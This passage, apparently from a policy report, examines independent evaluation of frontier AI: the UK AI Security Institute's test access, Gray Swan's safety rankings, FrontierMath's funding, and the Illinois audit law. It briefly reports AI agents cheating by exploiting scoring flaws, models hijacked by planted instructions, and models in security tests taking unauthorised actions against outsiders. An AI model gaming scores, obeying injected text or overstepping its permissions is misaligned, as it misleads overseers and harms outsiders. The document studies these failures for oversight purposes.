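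Charnock and colleagues reported that the institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the institute's own estimates, that was enough time for little more than the light tier, which it considers quick but not very accurate. To get more time, it has considered testing an earlier, similar model that the company can supply sooner. But testers would then have to show that the two models were similar enough, and the institute considers how to do so an unsolved scientific problem.

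### The White House steps in

In early September 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Mythos 5.1 from the institute. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access.

A fuller explanation came on 24 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. An official said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". The request covered Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6,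 according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The companies had launched these models on 22 September, so the institute had already lost the chance to test them before release.

The White House had reversed its position by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, apparently counting from the first report of the request, but Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 at least two weeks before that report.

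The institute lost access because a foreign government asked two companies to wait. It had its own money and the support of its prime minister, and nothing in this episode suggests that it had offended anyone. A British law requiring tests before release would have helped only partly. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company under conflicting pressure from Washington might delay the model's British release.

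But being part of a government also helped. Narayan said the tests followed work with developers and the US government. METR's staff could have complained publicly, but could not have negotiated with the White House as representatives of an ally.

### What developers learn and the public doesn't

The institute reports its test results to the developer before release, so that the developer can strengthen weak safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing a government annual report, write that these tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

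Much of the detail has to stay secret, as with the Forum's warnings. The institute also handles companies' commercial secrets under government security rules. It restricts each set of information to named staff and gives each main company and pre-release test a code name, much as METR does.

The institute keeps some things from developers as well. It does not want to reveal its full testing method, for the same reason AVERI tried to keep its questions from Google. When it wrote its early account, it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that touched on national security, a problem a charity would rarely have. The institute can make its tests more realistic by using secret information about how terrorists or hostile states operate, but the government may then have its own reasons to keep the results secret.

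The AI Security Institute mostly publishes broader research. It reports on its website, for example, that two leading open models performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. These measurements are useful to a government planning its defences, but they don't show a customer whether a particular developer ignored the institute's advice.

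### Inspect, a tool that others adopted

The institute's most widely used product is probably Inspect, its free software for testing models. Staff built it for their own tests and published the code so that other evaluators could use it.

In a typical hacking test, the institute hides a piece of text, called a flag, on a target computer. The evaluator uses Inspect to give the model instructions and tools, let it work through many steps, and check whether it found the flag. A second model can mark written answers using a guide by human experts. Evaluators can reuse most of this work to test other models.

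According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, including some in the United States. They think it could become the standard tool for companies and charities. A shared tool makes tests cheaper for new evaluators and results easier to compare, although a mistake in it could affect many organisations' results at once. Inspect also gives the institute influence that doesn't depend on access to models, since evaluators could keep using it in September 2026 while the institute waited for new ones.

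The government has estimated that Britain's AI assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like the institute to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, with the national accreditation body certifying them. They acknowledge that this would take a political decision to widen the institute's remit. Helping these firms would also give the institute a reason to want them to succeed, which could make it slower to criticise a weak test from one of them.

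### The international network and its guidance

Britain's institute coordinates the international network of state institutes in 2026. Oliver Ilott, the institute's director, became the network's chair in July 2025, succeeding Elizabeth Kelly, who had resigned as head of the American institute after President Trump took office (Goo, 2025, *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*).

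The network dates from November 2024. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* links the removal of "safety" from the network's name to a decision to "re-focus" on the science of testing. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to measure it, so the narrower focus may have helped keep the network together.

The network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators around its 2026 meeting in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises evaluators to:

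1. Decide why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure.
2. Choose a test that measures it and is neither too easy nor too hard.
3. Check whether the model might have seen the questions in training.
4. Adjust the instructions until they suit the purpose of the test, recording each change.
5. Compare the automatic marking with human marking on a sample of answers.

This is sound advice for a new evaluator and would prevent many bad tests. But the guidance covers only existing automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, measures of how a model tends to behave, and how to interpret results. METR and Apollo do much of their work in those areas. The guidance has sections on choosing, designing and running tests, but none on who should pay the evaluator or control publication.

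Members have begun to discuss publication separately. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. The members had earlier agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, a standard that METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic would not meet.

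### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications and on protecting citizens from crime. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and closer ties with national security agencies. Hogarth said the institute had focused on security from the start.

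The government also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was disappointed. An AI system that unfairly rejects benefit claims can hurt many people without threatening national security, and critics feared that nobody in government would examine such harms as thoroughly. When Beaumont arrived from GCHQ later that year, MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* described the appointment as a further step away from safety.

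The institute's research topics suggest a smaller change. Before the renaming, it prioritised misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and safeguards. It now also lists alignment (whether AI does what people intend) and control (how to supervise AI that doesn't). It still studies how AI influences people's views. The critics were right that bias was no longer a priority, but research on losing control of AI seems to have grown since the renaming.

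The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Innovation" suggests that the body should help the industry grow, while "security" still refers to danger. Neither government needed the consent of an independent board to make the change.

Political control can also give a warning more weight. On 29 November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham about the dangers of advanced AI, and the prime minister's office published their letter the next day. They warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham gave a similar warning to a parliamentary committee that day and called for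 an international agreement in 2027.

Few charities could get a prime minister's attention so quickly. But the letter supported something Burnham already wanted, so it is little evidence of what would happen to an unwelcome one. The institute has been willing to publish embarrassing news about its own work. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), its staff examined why models in its security tests had taken unauthorised actions against outsiders. It would be harder for the institute to report that a model the government had just bought for the civil service was unsafe.

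## Companies founded by people from safety organisations

The UK AI Security Institute recruited several of its leaders from AI companies. People also move in the other direction, founding companies while they work for a safety organisation or soon after they leave one. Donors helped to pay for the knowledge, contacts and reputation that these founders bring, but usually have no say in how the company uses them.

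### The Center for AI Safety and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks founded and runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and policy work on extreme risks from AI. In 2024 the Center's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety standards for developers of advanced AI. *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Hendrycks played a big role in drafting the bill. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests AI models and sells tools to secure them. Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July 2024, while the bill was before the legislature.

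Three days later Pirate Wires (2024), an online technology publication, pointed out that Gray Swan's tools seemed well suited to supplying the audit data the bill would require. If so, a law Hendrycks had helped to write would have created customers for a company he partly owned.

Gray Swan (2024) replied on 25 July that it had no position on the bill and that it is "not and will not be an AI compliance auditing company". Hendrycks gave up his whole stake and stayed on as an unpaid adviser. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

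The reply was only partly convincing, because a company can gain from a law without designing anything for it. For example, a developer facing its first audit would probably buy more security testing beforehand. Still, Hendrycks agreed to give up the shares within a week of the criticism, which doesn't suggest he backed the bill to make money.

Hendrycks divested after much of the drafting was done, so the divestment couldn't remove doubts about clauses he had already influenced. Gray Swan also didn't say who would get the shares. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical founder of an AI company who gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an organisation that evaluates the company. Nothing suggests that Hendrycks did anything similar, but Gray Swan could easily have ruled it out.

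Hendrycks has handled his other company roles more carefully. In 2023 he became safety adviser to Elon Musk's xAI for $1 a year and no shares. He told Time that these terms were meant to avoid conflicts of interest. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025) still listed him as xAI's safety adviser in April 2025. In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels training data for AI developers, for $12 a year.

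These terms address financial interest but not loyalty or the wish to keep a position of influence. Hendrycks expected xAI to become a leading company whatever he did, and preferred to help make its systems safe. That is a reasonable choice, but anyone reading the Center's criticism of another developer would want to know that its director had advised a competitor.

### Gray Swan ranks its customers

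In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models do on its safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks and includes reports on 78 models. One benchmark gives AI agents 25 ordinary tasks and measures how often they cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 20 models tested, cheating in 0.8% of runs. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site that carried TechCrunch's report. Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) did worst. The result was good publicity for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, put both companies in the headline.

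*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stress-test models before release. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, in which participants sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the developer Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for its public contest in October.

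Gray Swan has a closer tie to OpenAI through Zico Kolter, its co-founder and chief scientist, who also chairs OpenAI's safety committee. Gray Swan found OpenAI's models the least likely to cheat, and OpenAI uses Gray Swan's tests. Either role could bias his work in the other. A harsh ranking might embarrass OpenAI, and a committee chair with a stake in Gray Swan would gain if OpenAI bought more testing from it.

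The results don't consistently favour customers, though. Google DeepMind had the worst score for cheating but the best for resisting hidden instructions that an attacker plants in a web page or file. Nvidia worked with Gray Swan on 12 new safety tests, yet its Nemotron model was the easiest to hijack in this way, with at least one of 15 attacks succeeding 94.3% of the time. Hendrycks may still advise both Gray Swan and xAI, which created Grok, but Grok did not benefit in the results.

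Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control, but at least some of its money presumably comes from the developers it ranks. The tracker's front page shows the scores and links to an independence policy, but doesn't say who Gray Swan's customers are or mention Kolter's post at OpenAI. The tracker's list of changes for 2 December also mentions results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which Gray Swan had apparently made safer itself. If so, it is ranking its own product alongside its customers'.

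Outsiders can't easily check the ranking because Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers don't train on them. Gray Swan could share the 25 cheating tasks confidentially with an evaluator that has no developers as customers, and publish whether that evaluator got the same ranking.

### Who owned the FrontierMath problems

Epoch AI is a non-profit that measures and forecasts progress in AI. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of new and very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. The best models at the time solved about 2% of them. In December OpenAI announced o3, a model that solved just over 25%, and the public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

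OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

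OpenAI could train a model on the answers. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said that OpenAI had agreed not to, but only verbally. A developer can also benefit without training on the answers. It could run twenty versions of a half-finished model on the benchmark, keep the best one and repeat the process the following week. It would then have chosen the final model partly because it does well on those problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with o3.

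If a model does much worse on the 50 problems with withheld solutions than on the rest, its overall score is probably inflated. Epoch can use this comparison as a check, but it is fairly crude, because a model that can really solve 25% of such problems would often score anywhere between about 13% and 37% on a set of 50. OpenAI also had the wording of these problems, so it could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them.

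More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. According to The Decoder, a contractor complained that the contributors didn't know about OpenAI's role even after the o3 announcement, and that most believed only Epoch would use their work. This mattered because a mathematician who worries about AI might be willing to write a problem to help warn the public about progress, but refuse to write one for OpenAI.

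Fortune (2025) reported that Besiroglu apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch did need permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement. According to Besiroglu, the contract also barred Epoch from revealing that OpenAI had access to the problems. But Epoch had told only some contributors that an AI company was paying, and it later acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling the rest.

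Epoch then promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data before they start work, and to publish both. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its engagements with AI companies, including two for OpenAI in 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data. It also gives the size of nearly every large donation, and those from Coefficient Giving, Epoch's main donor, total about $47.8 million since 2022. It doesn't give the amounts OpenAI or Google pays, so readers can't tell what share of Epoch's income comes from OpenAI's contracts.

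Epoch also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that they would rise when AI is advancing quickly and Epoch's work matters most. This is a clever hedge for a forecaster, but it is awkward because Epoch's test results could affect what investors think of AI companies.

### From Epoch to Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu and two Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a startup that aimed to "enable the full automation of the economy". Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that the company described its possible market as all the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year.

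Mechanize planned to build simulated workplaces in which AI models could practise office jobs. This work is close to designing benchmarks, which also need realistic tasks and an automatic way to mark the answers. An evaluator runs a task a few times and reports the score, but a developer can train a model on the same task by running it thousands of times and rewarding each success. People who learn to write good tests at a non-profit therefore also learn to make good training material.

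Many people who had trusted Epoch were angry. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu, "You are a traitor." Another critic saw the startup as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been helping to make AI more capable. Others asked whether Mechanize would pay for anything it took from Epoch, and whether donors who had given to reduce the dangers of AI should get unspent money back.

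Epoch had raised money and recruited staff among people worried about AI, and some of them understandably assumed that it shared their worries. They may have misread Epoch from the start. It describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good, and acknowledges that some of its projects may speed that progress up. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, said in 2025 that he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of those risks as he learned more. Neither Epoch nor the three founders appear to have broken a public promise.

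The announcement evidently didn't deter Coefficient Giving, which gave Epoch $8.5 million that month, though it may have decided on that grant earlier, and $22.7 million in October 2026, its largest grant to Epoch so far. Researchers who are enthusiastic about AI can still provide a donor with good data on it, but a donor who wants to slow AI down has more reason to ask what they believe.

### Luthien's vacant seat

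Luthien is a small AI safety organisation that wants to sell products to people who use AI coding agents. It began as a non-profit and decided in early 2026 to become a public benefit corporation. It had won a place at Seldon Lab, a San Francisco startup accelerator that required a for-profit structure. Luthien also complained that grants moved more slowly than the market, and that it was still waiting for the US tax authority to decide whether donations to it would be tax-deductible.

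Luthien contacted all its funders and agreed case by case what to do with their grants. It modelled the change partly on Apollo's, but didn't have to buy any intellectual property from the non-profit because the founders had assigned their inventions directly to the new company. This makes sense for ideas the founders already owned, but not necessarily for anything they built with grant money while working for the non-profit. Luthien didn't say whether there was any such work.

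Luthien's main protection against drifting from its mission is its founders' control. Their shares carry seven votes each, so if all other shares carry one, the founders keep a majority of votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. This protects the mission from investors but not from the founders themselves, and a co-founder's plans can change, as happened at Epoch. Luthien's charter also provides for a mission director elected by a separate body. Luthien has put off that appointment with no deadline, whereas Apollo had filled its first mission seat by the time it announced its conversion.

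### Do products spread safety work faster?

The founders' main argument is that companies can put safety work into use faster. A paper on supervising coding agents helps only if an engineer reads it, builds something from it and persuades an employer to use it. A product can start working the day a customer installs it, and customers complain when it doesn't work. Sales can also pay for the next version without an eight-month wait for a grant. A better tool that arrives in two years may be too late if companies are adopting agents now.

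Gray Swan offers some support for this. Since September 2024 its public contests have produced 8.5 million conversations in which people tried to make 147 models misbehave, and it has paid participants more than $1 million in prizes. Few academic projects could collect that many attacks. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in 2024 skilled contestants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day, and that developers had since made them substantially more robust. Gray Swan probably contributed to this, although developers had many other reasons to improve their defences. Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety.

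A company has to sell what customers want. Businesses will pay to stop attackers from hijacking their agents, because hijackings cost them money. A developer seems less likely to pay for research on whether it should build its next model at all. A company may also keep its test results private instead of publishing them for anyone to read. Safety tools can spread without a company behind them, as the British institute's free testing software, Inspect, has done.

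The argument for products is therefore strongest for tools like Luthien's, which customers can try and reject. It is much weaker for rankings and benchmarks, which people use only if they trust whoever produced them.

### What would have changed each outcome

Disclosure would have made the most difference at Epoch. The contract allowed Epoch to tell every mathematician at the outset that an AI company was paying, but Epoch would have had to negotiate for the right to add that the company could see the problems. Some mathematicians would probably have declined if they had known both facts, and the rest would have had little reason to complain. Transluce goes further and requires developers to disclose when they have paid for one of its evaluations. Under a similar rule for benchmarks, OpenAI would have had to mention that it had funded the benchmark when it presented o3's score.

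Better contract terms would have protected the score. Epoch could have asked OpenAI for a written ban on training with the problems or using them to choose between versions of a model, and could have finished the 50-problem set before anyone announced a result. OpenAI might have refused, and Epoch may not have been able to insist, since it had approached several other possible funders first. Better terms might have meant a smaller benchmark.

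Hendrycks should have sold his shares before the Center began work on the bill. Disclosing the conflict of interest would have informed legislators but not removed it, and recusing himself would have been awkward because he headed the organisation. Selling earlier would have left the bill's opponents with one less argument, but probably wouldn't have saved the bill. Much of the technology industry opposed it for other reasons, chiefly that it might stifle innovation.

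The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter limits other business with developers only for embedded evaluators, so the limit doesn't apply to the tracker. Gray Swan can't divest from its customers, but it could publish the share of its revenue that comes from each developer beside that developer's scores. Kolter could stay out of tracker decisions about OpenAI, and out of OpenAI's decisions about buying from Gray Swan.

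No reasonable rule would have prevented the founding of Mechanize, because researchers are free to change their views and leave. But Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay at Epoch for about a month after announcing the company. Epoch could require staff to report a planned startup as soon as they look for investors, and then take them off confidential work that the startup could use. It could also share unpublished material with former staff only on the terms it would offer anyone else. These rules would have let Epoch respond to the suspicion that Mechanize was taking something donors had paid for.

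Luthien could still appoint its mission director before it sells more shares, while the founders have the votes to do it. A fiscal sponsor might have solved part of Luthien's original problem by accepting tax-deductible gifts on its behalf straight away. That wouldn't have satisfied the accelerator, but Luthien would have needed the accelerator's money less.

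## Who should pay and choose the auditors: the Illinois law and its alternatives

Most of the outside assessments described so far were voluntary, but an Illinois law will require the largest developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had similar safety laws, but Illinois was the first state to require audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers will still choose and pay their auditors, so they can look for lenient ones.

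### What the Illinois law requires

The law passed the Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. OpenAI has endorsed the framework shared by the three states' laws as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting both the original run and later training, and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The rule presumably covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It would miss a company that trained a very powerful model before its revenue passed that threshold.

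Each covered developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident could involve a model that helps someone make a weapon, commits a serious crime without human supervision, or escapes its developer's control. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it handles models that only its own staff use.

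The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these duties, explains any material deviation, and assesses the developer's internal controls. But the law sets no maximum level of risk, and the developer writes the framework. A company that promised three easy tests and ran them all could pass, while one that ran twenty-nine of the thirty hard tests it promised might have a deviation to explain. The law may therefore give developers a reason to promise less, although anyone can read the frameworks and notice a weak one.

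The auditor's most useful power may be to compare what a company publishes with what it knows. The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and auditors can see unredacted versions of everything a developer publishes under it. METR has compared Anthropic's public and private estimates of its research speed-up, and an Illinois auditor could make that kind of comparison every year. A court might not find wording like Anthropic's misleading, because the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

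#### How the law defines independence

A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results. The auditor must also be competent and have experience working with experts on the safety of frontier models.

The law doesn't define "financial interest". The term presumably covers shares, so Anthropic could not hire Goodfire as its auditor while holding a stake in the company. It is less clear whether the term covers a large contract for something other than an audit, such as Apollo's monitoring software. The ban also applies to the audit organisation and not expressly to its staff. An individual auditor could own shares in the developer, or have worked there until a month earlier, provided the report disclosed any resulting conflict. Brundage and his co-authors would bar lead auditors from holding such shares.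 The law also doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor.

#### Who sees the report, and who can act on it

The auditor gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

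The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general also receive a redacted copy. The law gives them no clear right to the full report, though it exempts unredacted copies from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that they might obtain one. The lack of a clear right seems to be the law's worst weakness. The attorney general could presumably demand the full report in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue, and that reason might be in the redacted part. The auditor may be unable to help, because the developer can require confidentiality and the law's whistleblower protections cover only the developer's own employees.

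After a hearing, the emergency management agency can itself fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false yearly disclosure statement about the developer's owners and contacts. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for skipping an audit or misleading the public about risk, and has to sue to get them. Those penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A thorough audit could easily cost more than the fine for skipping it, so the threat of bad publicity may matter more than the penalty.

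### How the European code differs

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for developers to have outsiders evaluate their models, including after release. Brundage and colleagues explain that signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and complies is presumed to be obeying the EU's AI Act. Many developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

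An evaluator under the European code might discover that a model helps people make weapons, while an Illinois auditor might only confirm that the company had run the weapons tests it promised. The two checks would work well together, because a company can follow a poor plan or fail to follow a good one.

The European requirement also exempts companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Illinois law has no such exception. If a developer in Illinois cannot find a competent auditor in 2028, it will have to hire an incompetent one or break the law.

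### An experiment with pollution auditors

Suppose a developer pays an auditor $2 million a year under a contract that bars any payment that depends on the findings, as the Illinois law requires. The auditor still has a reason to soften its reports, because a harsh report this year may mean no contract next year, and other developers will hear about it. An auditor known to be lenient can expect more work.

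Factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, hired their pollution auditors on similar terms. The state also had safeguards that Illinois lacks. Gujarat recertified auditors every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could withdraw the certificate of anyone who filed false reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

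- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit. Other plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was often less than honest measurements would have cost.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
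- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings were just below that limit. The new rules made such false readings 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully on the plants that hadn't hired them. This suggests that the old system made ordinary auditors dishonest, and that replacing them with better people would not have been enough.

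Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research centre to which the four economists belong. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

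Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to bring a serious penalty. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was slightly above.

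The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the treated plants got all four together. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, so the bonus itself probably helped. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state. Software now picks each plant's auditor, and the plant pays a fixed price. J-PAL doesn't give a later figure for false reports, so it is hard to know whether the improvement lasted.

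### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for Illinois is that certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence did not keep auditors honest when plants chose their own auditors and hardly anyone rechecked their work. An AI auditor may care more about its reputation than a small firm in Surat did, because people in the field know one another. Duflo and colleagues accept that a concentrated market can give auditors better incentives, but add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to keep reports reliable without oversight.

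Random assignment is harder with few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all trained to take much the same measurements. A random draw among AI evaluators could send SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, to investigate whether a model deceives its developer. An auditor also needs months to understand a frontier developer. A better system would pick at random from two or three suitable teams and keep the chosen team for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest something close to this for complicated businesses.

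AI audits are also harder to check by repeating them. Two people with the same equipment should get similar readings from one chimney, but two honest teams could disagree about whether a model would try to escape human control. This is less of a problem for the Illinois audit, which mostly checks whether a company did what it promised. A second team could read the same records to see whether and when the company ran a test, and what it did about the result. For questions about a model's behaviour, the company could keep a frozen copy of the model for the second team, since the public version might have changed by then.

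Every repeat check also exposes a company's secrets to more people. The Illinois law already lets developers restrict what auditors copy and require them to work on the developer's premises, so a second visit under the same rules seems an acceptable risk.

The most important difference is in the penalties. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, whereas the Illinois attorney general can ask a court for a fine that would be tiny for OpenAI. More honest auditors would still help customers, investors and legislators, but the experiment gives little reason to expect developers to change their behaviour if bad reports have no serious consequences for them.

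### Four other arrangements

These proposals could replace the Illinois system or add to it.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who controls the body in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois law** | The developer | The developer | A state agency and the attorney general, neither of which approves auditors |
| **Separate selection** | A public agency or a random draw | The developer, at a fixed price | The government that runs the agency |
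| **Pooled fund** | The fund | Developers jointly | An independent non-profit board, with no agreed way of appointing it |
| **Licensed verifiers** | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | The federal government |
| **Overseer of auditors** | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | A federal commission in accounting; disputed for AI |

#### Developers pay but do not choose

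Illinois could adopt Gujarat's current system with a fairly small amendment. The Illinois General Assembly has already required each large developer to pay its share of the cost of administering the law. The state could collect audit fees the same way, keep a list of qualified auditors and choose one for each company.

The emergency management agency would be the obvious body to run the draw, and it answers to the governor, so developers would have a reason to lobby both. They would probably focus on the list of eligible auditors, because software can make the draw fair but someone still has to decide who is in it. For example, a developer could press for security requirements that only a giant accounting firm could meet, to exclude a small evaluator it disliked.

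Supporters can reply that this is much harder than switching to another auditor. Duflo and colleagues point out that under separate selection, a company can't dismiss its auditor to get a better report or a lower price. The state would also have to set a fee that covers auditors' costs, because underpaid auditors will do less thorough work whoever chose them.

#### A pooled assessment fund

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, about what large American companies pay for a financial audit. The lower figure is more than METR spent in all of 2024.

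An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

The proposal doesn't settle who would appoint the non-profit's directors, which is where capture could most easily occur. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund, citing the fund's original, independent management as a precedent. The Forum has since taken over managing the fund, so the precedent now shows how companies can come to control a fund they pay for. Contributors could also threaten to stop paying.

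They would reply that no single company could reward or punish an assessor, and that a formula would make contributions grow without a yearly negotiation. That is an advantage over separate contracts, but companies could abandon a voluntary formula. A compulsory levy, which Brundage and colleagues list as one option, would be safer. They also suggest having insurers pay for audits. Koivula and Tlaie are more cautious about relying on insurance, because an AI disaster could affect the whole world at once.

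#### Licensed private verifiers

In June 2026, two members of the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would require large frontier developers nationwide to hire an independent verification organisation to audit them twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of the UK's institute, would license these organisations. The bill would also freeze state AI laws for three years, which would presumably suspend the Illinois audits.

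Licensing would keep out auditors who know nothing about AI, and the threat of losing a licence might restrain the rest. Licensing would also let the government oversee a technical field without hiring all the experts itself, which is hard because private firms can pay them more.

But developers would still choose their auditors from the list of licensed organisations, so each organisation would want to be the one developers preferred. Gujarat's auditors had the same incentive even though they were licensed. The licensing office would therefore need enough staff to repeat some of the audits, and the authority to revoke a licence when its results didn't match the auditor's.

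Licensing could also give politicians too much influence. The center is part of the executive branch, so an administration could use licensing to enforce stricter rules on conflicts of interest or exclude evaluators whose findings it disliked. A published standard and a right to appeal in court would offer some protection.

OpenAI has also proposed a federal system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI described the part that would override state laws in far more detail than the assessor institutions the system would depend on. Congress could make the transition safer by keeping state audits in force until federal audits begin.

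#### An overseer modelled on accounting

Brundage's model for an overseer of AI auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI equivalent could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

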